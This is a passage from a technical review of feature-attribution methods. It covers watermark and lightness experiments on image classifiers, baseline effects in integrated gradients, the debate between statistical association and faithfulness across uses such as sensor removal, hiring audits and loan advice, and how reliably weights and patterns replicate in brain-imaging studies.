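| Salience | Whenever it is visible, whatever the training |

A fifth possibility was that the scores depended on something else or on a mixture of these. If the informativeness hypothesis is right, the area where the watermark would be should also score high in photographs without it, at least when the watermark's position is fixed, because a missing watermark suggests a cat.

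The results came closest to the salience hypothesis. This table gives the average RIW for photographs with the watermark in its fixed position.

| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

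Without the watermark, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2 in every case. The watermark's presence in a test photograph accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW (measured by R²), depending on the method, but whether the watermark had been informative in training accounted for only 2% or 3%. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

### Edges, colors and lightness

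The researchers compared the attributions with an edge detector called the Laplace filter, which adds up a pixel's four neighbors and subtracts four times the pixel. The result is zero in a uniform area and large at a sharp edge. The filter does not use a network, yet its average RIW was 1.7 with the watermark and 1.1 without it, close to the values for integrated gradients. Even using the photograph's brightness values as scores gave an RIW of 1.4.

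To separate the effect of edges from that of brightness, the researchers reversed the numerical code, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest, and retrained the networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about equally well. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less credit than the same area without the watermark. So did integrated gradients, except in networks trained without watermarks, where there was no clear difference. Deconvolution still gave the watermarked area more credit, as did LRP-αβ in at least some of the networks. Since reversing the code leaves edges unchanged, the researchers conclude that most of these methods respond mainly to the size of the pixel values.

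A second study changed the lightness of whole images. It used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, each described by hue, lightness and saturation. In the informative version, the researchers darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the uninformative version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. Networks trained on the informative version had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar data, but 0.64 on the uninformative version.

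The researchers measured the lightness channel's share of the total score. Darkening and brightening were equally informative, so a method that scores features by how informative they are should have raised this share for both. Instead, the share was higher for brightened images than for normal ones and lower for darkened images, whichever version the networks had been trained on. The exception was deconvolution, which gave lightness a slightly higher share in both darkened and brightened images, but only when lightness had been informative in training.

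If attributions simply follow what stands out in a picture, they explain neither the model nor the data. A developer learns nothing about the network from a map that would look the same for a different one, and a doctor learns nothing about a disease if the map highlights a bright label as readily as a tumor. The researchers add that earlier successes may be partly coincidental, since brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out from the surrounding tissue.

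### Whether salience is the right explanation

The figure of 3% makes the effect of training look smaller than it was. An ideal method might give an RIW of 2 when a network that learned the shortcut sees the watermark, and 1 in all other cases. If half of the photographs have the watermark and half of the networks learned the shortcut, the type of training would account for only a third of that method's variation. The 3% should therefore be compared with 33% rather than 100%, though the gap is still large.

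Training also affected the average scores. Adding the watermark raised the RIW by 14% to 41% more in networks that had learned the shortcut than in networks trained on the uninformative watermark, depending on the method. When the comparison includes networks that had never seen the watermark, training accounts for 8% to 31% of the variation. The 31% is for Deconvolution, and is not far below the 45% that the watermark's presence accounts for. The researchers accept that informativeness and novelty play some part.

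All three kinds of network may also have responded to the watermark. The first group relied on it, the second may have learned to cancel it, and the third may have been disturbed by it. The classification results support this last possibility, since the AUROC of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 or 0.85 when watermarks appeared. High scores in all three groups could therefore accurately reflect functional dependence. Measuring how much each network's output changes when the watermark is added would test this. The researchers had suitable pairs of photographs but did not report this measurement, so their results show that the scores fail to follow information about the target but leave open whether they describe the networks.

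Taking absolute values discards the signs of the scores, which are relevant evidence. If two watermark pixels score 3 and −3 in one network and 3 and 3 in another, and all other pixels score the same in both, the RIW is identical even though the two contributions cancel in the first network and push the output in the same direction in the second. A network that cancels a watermark might differ in this way from one that uses it as a sign of a dog. The researchers chose absolute values to measure importance regardless of class, but the signed total over the watermark might have distinguished the networks better.

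Much of the evidence about brightness may come from the choice of baseline. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP compared each photograph with an all-zero baseline. In the usual encoding, zero is black, so a bright pixel is far from the baseline and can get a high score. When the encoding is reversed, zero is white and the same pixel is close to the baseline.

In a linear network that gives a weight of 1 to both a watermark pixel with value 0.9 and a background pixel with value 0.3, the pixels' scores are 0.9 and 0.3. After the reversal, the values are 0.1 and 0.7, an equivalent network has weights of −1, and the scores are −0.1 and −0.7. Both sets of scores are correct, but the first compares the picture with black and the second compares it with white. The lightness results fit this account, because darkened images had an average lightness of one third and brightened images two thirds.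 Deconvolution, the exception, also fits, because it is the only one of the five methods that does not multiply by the input values. The account does not fully explain LRP-αβ, which follows brightness in one study but not consistently in the other.

A better baseline for directly measuring the network's dependence on the watermark would be the same photograph without it. Only the watermark's pixels would then differ from the baseline, so by the completeness axiom, the integrated gradients scores would add up to the change in output that the watermark causes. With a baseline of zero, the scores instead add up to the difference in output between the photograph and an all-zero input, and the experiments show how easily users could mistake these scores for evidence of a shortcut.

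Because the RIW averages over a region, it does not show whether the animal's face scored higher than the watermark, which the researchers acknowledge may have happened in some images. Two maps can also have equal RIW values without agreeing pixel by pixel, so the similarity to the edge detector is only partial evidence that a method ignores the network.

The five methods are a narrow selection. Three behave similarly because they combine gradients with input values. The other two use modified backward rules, a kind of rule that Sixt and colleagues found can lose information from a network's later layers. The experiments did not include the plain gradient, LIME or any pattern-based method, so they cannot show whether patterns would have done better. The networks had only three convolutional layers, and other designs might behave differently. Those in the watermark study also learned from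 just 6,720 photographs each.

None of these points justifies using an attribution map to judge whether a network relies on a feature, which is the practice the experiments were meant to test. A user normally has one network and no comparison group. If integrated gradients give a watermark an RIW of 1.8, the user cannot tell whether the network relies on it, because the value is 1.7 for networks trained on an uninformative watermark and 2.4 for networks that have never seen one. The evidence that the maps are mostly independent of the network is weaker.

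### What constructed data cannot show

Researchers who construct the data also decide how strong the suppressors are. XAI-TRIS set how much to smooth the noise, and *Scrutinizing XAI* set the distractor's strength relative to the signal. The resulting error rates apply only to data built with those settings, not to hospital records or loan applications.

Knowing where the information is in the data also does not reveal which part of it a network uses. In the linear XAI-TRIS task, a T appears in one place for one class and an L in another place for the other class. A network could detect only the T and assign images without it to the other class. The benchmark marks both places as informative, which is correct for the data, but the network may use only one of them. To test functional dependence, researchers would have to set the model's weights by hand, as in the four-sensor example, or measure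 how its output changes when they edit its inputs.

Artificial signals also tend to be conspicuous. *Feature salience* warns that this can inflate the scores of attribution methods, for example when a benchmark inserts artificial lesions into medical images. It recommends new tests in which the informative features blend into the background. Such tests would distinguish methods that find informative features from methods that find edges, but their designers would still have to define the right answer in advance. For the same images and the same linear classifier, the pattern will rank first if the right answer is the pixels associated with the target, and the gradient will rank first if it is the pixels the output depends on.

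## Which question each use of attributions needs answered

A benchmark has only one right answer for everyone, but people use attributions for different purposes. An engineer with too many sensors, an official auditing a hiring model and a doctor looking for signs of disease need different information. A third position in the dispute is therefore that the right aim depends on the use, and that neither functional dependence nor association with the target is right in general.

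Haufe and colleagues (2026) accept much of this. They treat "explanation" as an umbrella term for giving people the information they ask for, so several kinds of explanation can be correct. They describe a developer who wants to remove unused inputs, a regulator who wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects hiring decisions, and a physician who wants to be sure a clinical model does not rely on confounded inputs. In their view, no single explanation can answer all three questions. They want researchers to find out what users need, turn that need into a formal problem, and only then design a method. Nobody can formally prove that the problem matches what the users meant, so Haufe and colleagues recommend that people from several disciplines agree on it.

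Moshkovitz and colleagues also want definitions tied to a purpose, such as debugging, auditing, scientific insight or decision support. But they consider faithfulness necessary in most cases, with an exception for when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

The two groups agree that the purpose comes first. Haufe and his co-authors say most purposes require the statistical association property (SAP), while Moshkovitz and her co-authors say most require faithfulness. Five uses show where each requirement applies.

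### Dropping a sensor

If the laboratory wants to save money by disconnecting sensors from its model x1 − x2, it needs to know which sensors the model functionally depends on. Sensors x3 and x4 have weights of zero, so the laboratory can disconnect both without changing any output. An engineer who chose sensors by their association with the target would keep x3 unnecessarily and disconnect x2, which would change the model's outputs.

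If the laboratory can retrain the model, it instead needs to know whether a sensor adds information about the target beyond what the other sensors provide, which is conditional association. Suppose it has a duplicate of x1 and the model gives each copy a weight of 0.5. The laboratory could remove either copy and lose nothing after retraining, even though neither weight is zero. Marginal association matters for choosing a backup in case both x1 and x2 fail. Sensor x3 would be a good choice because it also records the brain signal.

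### Finding a model's reliance on noise

A developer checking the badly fitted model x1 − x2 + 0.5·x4 also needs to know about functional dependence, since a method with the SAP would hide the weight on x4. But the weights alone do not identify the fault, because x2 and x4 both have nonzero weights and neither contains any brain signal.

The developer can tell x2 and x4 apart by setting each in turn to its mean and measuring the squared error on new recordings. The full model has an error of 0.25. Removing x4 reduces it to 0, while removing x2 raises it to 1.25. This use therefore requires functional dependence to find the inputs that affect the model's output, and data on the target to find which of those inputs increase its error.

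For a shortcut such as the watermark, the developer also needs to know whether its association with the target will hold where people use the model.

### Auditing a hiring model

An auditor who finds a weight on a protected attribute needs to know whether the model exploits the attribute or cancels it out. The table adds two cases to the earlier hiring example, in which the group label g is 1 or −1 and both groups are equally skilled. Each gap is the average for the g = 1 group minus the average for the g = −1 group.

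| Situation | Weight on g | Gap in output | Gap in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test favors g = 1, and the model corrects for this | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The test is accurate, and the model penalizes g = 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| The test is accurate, but the target is managers' ratings, which penalize g = 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| The test favors g = 1, and the model ignores g | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first three rows have the same weight, but the gap in output differs between the first row and the other two. Someone checking association with the target would notice g in the third row but not in the second, where the model is just as unfair.

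The last row shows the result if an employer sees the weight in the first row and deletes g from the model. The model no longer uses the group label, but it now favors one group. A rule against using the group label and a rule requiring equal average outputs can therefore conflict, and auditors need a different score to enforce each.

The third row also requires causal knowledge, in this case of how the ratings came about. The model predicts its target perfectly, and g is associated with that target. All the numbers could be the same whether the managers rate people unfairly and the model has copied their bias, or the ratings are accurate and the groups differ in some other aspect of performance.

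### Looking for disease markers

A researcher looking for a measurement that indicates a disease needs to know which features are associated with the target. A researcher who relied on weights could propose a suppressor like x2 and overlook a marker like x3.

*Application of machine learning models on predicting the length of hospital stay* used SHAP scores to interpret models for patients with fragility fractures. None of the inputs correlated significantly with length of stay, and different models produced very different scores. The paper concludes that, without such correlations, researchers should not draw clinical conclusions from importance scores unless the model's accuracy is close to 100%.

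The caution is reasonable, but high accuracy would not solve the problem. The model x1 − x2 predicts perfectly and still gives x2 a large weight. A lack of correlation also does not prove that an input is irrelevant, since the sample may be too small or the input may matter only in combination with others.

What counts as a marker also depends on the aim. In the breakfast example, a doctor should ask about carbohydrate intake because it makes the glucose reading more informative, even though it is not a sign of diabetes. Researchers putting together a set of tests therefore need conditional association.

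Finding a treatment requires causal knowledge. Haufe and his co-authors mention models that predict death in intensive care. Some researchers use these models to look for things to change, such as medications. But a drug could be associated with death only because doctors give it to the sickest patients.

### Advising a loan applicant

A rejected loan applicant who asks what to change may want to get the loan or to become more likely to repay it. To get the loan, the applicant needs to know how the model's decision depends on its inputs. Improving a factor associated with repayment does not help if the model uses neither it nor anything that changes with it.

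Good advice requires knowing how the inputs affect one another, as well as how the model's output depends on them, because changing one input often changes another. Suppose a bank approves people whose monthly income exceeds their debt payments by at least $1,000, and an applicant is $200 short. Adding $200 to the income input alone would reverse the decision. But if the applicant gets a $200 raise by taking a job that requires a car, with loan payments of $150 a month, they are still $150 short. The advice must also be possible to follow. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still useless if acting on it would require changing one's age or race.

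A loan applicant who wants to become more likely to repay needs to know what causes repayment. If the model lowers the score for having many bank cards, canceling one may raise the score without making repayment more likely. Haufe and colleagues observe that people usually assume advice such as canceling a card will change the real outcome as well as the model's output, and call it irresponsible to apply the advice on that assumption.

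Karimi and colleagues define the task as finding the smallest interventions, within a causal model of the inputs, that produce the desired output. In general, this requires complete knowledge of the causal model, which observational data cannot provide. They also developed algorithms that need only partial knowledge.

### Where the statistical association property is necessary

Haufe and his co-authors list three groups of purposes: diagnosing and correcting models and data, scientific discovery, and finding targets for intervention. They claim that the SAP is necessary for all three. They discuss removing unused inputs separately, later on, as a question about which inputs the model uses, so it does not contradict their claim. The other uses are more direct tests of it.

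| Use | What the user needs | Is the SAP necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a sensor without retraining | functional dependence | no |
| Finding reliance on noise | functional dependence and data on the target | no, it hides the fault |
| Auditing a hiring model | functional dependence, association with the output, and sometimes causal knowledge | no, it can hide unfair treatment |
| Finding a single disease marker | association with the target | yes |
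| Getting a loan approved | functional dependence and causal knowledge of the inputs | no |
| Becoming more likely to repay | causal knowledge of the target | not strictly |

The SAP is necessary when someone takes a high score as evidence that an input is informative about the target by itself, as in the search for single markers.

The SAP both helps and hinders checking a model against expert knowledge. A method with the SAP would prevent the radiologist in the earlier example from rejecting a good model because it uses a suppressor. But the method could never highlight a region unrelated to cancer, so it could not reveal that a bad model relied on one.

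For interventions on the target, the SAP is a rough guide. Most causes are associated with their effects, so it rules out many useless proposals. But it also rules out causes that work only in combination, like the coins in the exclusive-or example, and it does not rule out symptoms.

### What practitioners say they want

Many users have more than one of these purposes. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used methods for explaining trained models, asking each about a recent project and allowing several answers. Of these respondents, 58.8% wanted to understand patterns in data, 58.8% wanted to increase trust, and 52.9% wanted to debug or improve a model. Only 8.8% mentioned complying with regulations.

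These percentages correspond to 20 people who sought patterns in data and 18 who were debugging, so at least four did both in the same project. Debugging requires scores that measure functional dependence, while learning about the data usually requires scores that measure association with the target, so a single column of scores is unlikely to serve both purposes.

Most commonly, respondents checked an explanation by comparing it with expert knowledge (44.1%). This favors explanations that match what experts believe about the target, even if the model works differently. Another 23.5% did not check whether their explanations were correct. Respondents chose methods more often because they were easy to use or well documented (52.9%) than because rigorous research supported them (29.4%).

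The survey shows that some practitioners have each aim, but not how common each aim is. Even if the 34 respondents had been a random sample, which they were not, the margin of error on the 58.8% would be about 17 percentage points. About 70% of the respondents worked at universities, and Moshkovitz and her co-authors acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. The percentages also cover all kinds of explanation, and only 24 of the 34 respondents had used feature attribution.

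### Weights and patterns in brain imaging

Thomas and colleagues point out that brain-imaging researchers often use a model only as a tool for studying how brain activity relates to mental states, whereas researchers working on images and text often care only about prediction. In a growing branch of brain imaging, researchers predict behavior from functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together. Their models have one weight for each pair of regions.

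According to *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health*, most earlier studies interpreted a model's weights or the list of connections it had selected. The paper calls this highly misleading and gives an example with two connections. One measures a test score minus the person's head movement in the scanner, and the other, a suppressor, measures only the movement. A model that predicts the score perfectly gives both the same weight.

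The paper instead uses patterns, which brain researchers usually call Haufe-transformed weights. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* justifies its use of them with almost the same example.

This is the right choice for researchers who want to know which connections vary with behavior. But the example works only if head movement is unrelated to the test score. If restless children move more and do worse on the test, the second connection is associated with the score and gets a nonzero value in the pattern. Patterns remove suppressors but not confounders, so researchers must still account for head movement separately.

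### How well weights and patterns replicate

A brain map is of little scientific use if another sample of people produces a different one. Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, tested whether this happens with healthy young adults. They drew 400 unrelated people at random, split them into two groups of 200 and trained a separate model on each group. They then measured how well the two models' 70,500 weights agreed, using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. They repeated the procedure 100 times.

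The weights agreed poorly, with an average ICC between 0.11 and 0.15 for three measures of cognition under ridge regression. Patterns raised the average to between 0.18 and 0.36, but the ICC varied much more from one split to another. For fluid intelligence, the average was 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so a researcher with only one pair of samples could easily find no agreement. In one case, predicting sex with kernel ridge regression, patterns agreed slightly less than weights (0.44 against 0.48).

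Tian and Zalesky also warn against the common shortcut of comparing weights between the rounds of a cross-validation. The training sets in those rounds share most of their participants, so the agreement looks better than it is.

Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, repeated the comparison with 5,260 children and 36 measures of behavior. They split the children in half in 126 ways. The table gives the average ICC for kernel ridge regression. "Separate tests" measure the association between each connection and the behavior without a predictive model.

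| Behavior | Weights | Separate tests | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Personality | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Mental health | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

Patterns from samples of 200 children replicated better than weights from the full sample. Patterns also agreed well between types of model, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.97. The model for cognition had a pattern ICC of 0.75 even though its predictions had an average correlation of only 0.16 with the actual scores, so reliable patterns did not require near-perfect accuracy. However, among the 36 measures, those that the models predicted better tended to have more reliable patterns.

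The two studies disagree about how reliable the separate tests are. Tian and Zalesky found them the most reliable, though still with an ICC below 0.4, while Chen, Ooi and their co-authors found patterns clearly more reliable than the tests. The second study is better evidence because its sample is much larger and it found larger differences.

It may seem odd that patterns can replicate better than separate tests, since the pattern of an ordinary least-squares model is just each input's covariance with the target, apart from scale. The penalty in ridge regression is a possible reason. Suppose two inputs have a covariance matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and by chance their covariances with the target differ between two samples. With a penalty of λ = 3, the results are:

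| Quantity | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0.42, −0.08) | (−0.08, 0.42) | −0.38 |
| Covariance with the target | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 0.60 |
| Covariance with the output | (1.75, 1.25) | (1.25, 1.75) | 0.95 |

The pattern is the last row divided by a constant, so it has the same similarity. The order is the same as in the study of children. Because the two inputs mostly vary together, the penalty keeps most of what they share and removes most of the difference between them. If that difference is due to chance, shrinking it is correct. If the first input really is more closely associated with the target, the pattern will understate this in every sample.

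Chen, Ooi and colleagues prove a general version of this point. The expected squared error of a set of scores is the squared bias plus the variance between samples. High reliability means low variance, so it is necessary for correct scores but not sufficient. A method that always returned the same map would be perfectly reliable, even if the map were wrong. Weights that change from sample to sample cannot be accurate, so the brain studies give a good reason not to interpret raw weights as brain maps, but they do not establish that the patterns are correct.

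The same formula, applied to predictions, shows why a model with unreliable weights can still predict well. For a linear model, errors Δw in the weights add Δwᵀ Σx Δw to the prediction error. With the covariance matrix above, raising both weights by 1 adds 18, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 adds only 2. The data therefore determine the sum of the two weights much more precisely than their difference.

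An individual person's map can also differ from one visit to the next. *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction* (2026) compared attributions for 74 people who returned for repeat scans. The average correlation was about 0.94 between maps from two halves of the same session, but only about 0.61 between maps from different visits. Some of the drop may reflect real changes in people's brains between visits. The model also explained only 5% and 9% of the variance in the two cognitive tests it predicted, so even a stable map would be weak evidence about a person's cognition.

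### Reporting both

Researchers can use more than one score. *Predicting long-term outcome in anorexia nervosa* used two for a classifier that distinguished patients from healthy people by brain structure. The first was a pattern, the correlation of each brain measure with the classifier's risk score. The second was permutation importance, which the researchers used to find which important measures provided the most information that other measures did not.

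For a linear model, the simplest version is to print each input's weight and pattern side by side. The table shows what a reader could conclude if the model predicts well and the estimates are precise enough to distinguish zero from nonzero.

| Weight | Pattern | Example | What a reader can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nonzero | nonzero | x1 | The output depends on this input and varies with it. | Whether the input causes the target, is caused by it or is confounded |
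| nonzero | zero | x2 | The model needs this input, probably to cancel something in another one. It is not a marker by itself. | What it cancels |
| zero | nonzero | x3 | The model ignores this input, which still varies with the output. It may be a marker, a backup or a stand-in for an input the model uses. | Whether it would improve a different model |
| zero | zero | x4 | The laboratory can disconnect this input, which shows no linear association with the output. | Whether it matters in combination with other inputs or in a nonlinear way |

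The signs of the weight and the pattern are informative too. An input with a negative weight and a positive pattern is higher when the output is higher, but raising it alone lowers the output. A reader who saw only one of the two numbers would get one of these relationships wrong.

The two columns are not enough if the model is faulty. In the model x1 − x2 + 0.5·x4, the noise sensor x4 falls into the same row as x1. A third column, giving each input's covariance with the target on new data, would separate them, since the covariance is 1 for x1 and 0 for x4. It would also separate the second and third rows of the hiring table.

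Clear labels matter as much as the extra columns. *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025) predicts a bone's strength from its internal structure. It states that its pattern describes covariance with the model's prediction and is "neither a causal effect nor a derivative" of strength. Readers who know this won't assume that changing a high-scoring part of the structure would strengthen the bone.

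For a neural network, the weight column would have to show something else, such as the gradient or the marginal Shapley value, which can differ from one prediction to the next. A pattern calculated from all the data is the same for every prediction, so the two columns would be harder to compare.

Readers may also draw the wrong conclusions from such a table. Haufe and colleagues point to a growing number of studies in which giving people explanations did not improve how well they and the model performed together. A study could test this by giving some doctors one column of the table and others all three, then asking which inputs they would measure, treat or ignore.
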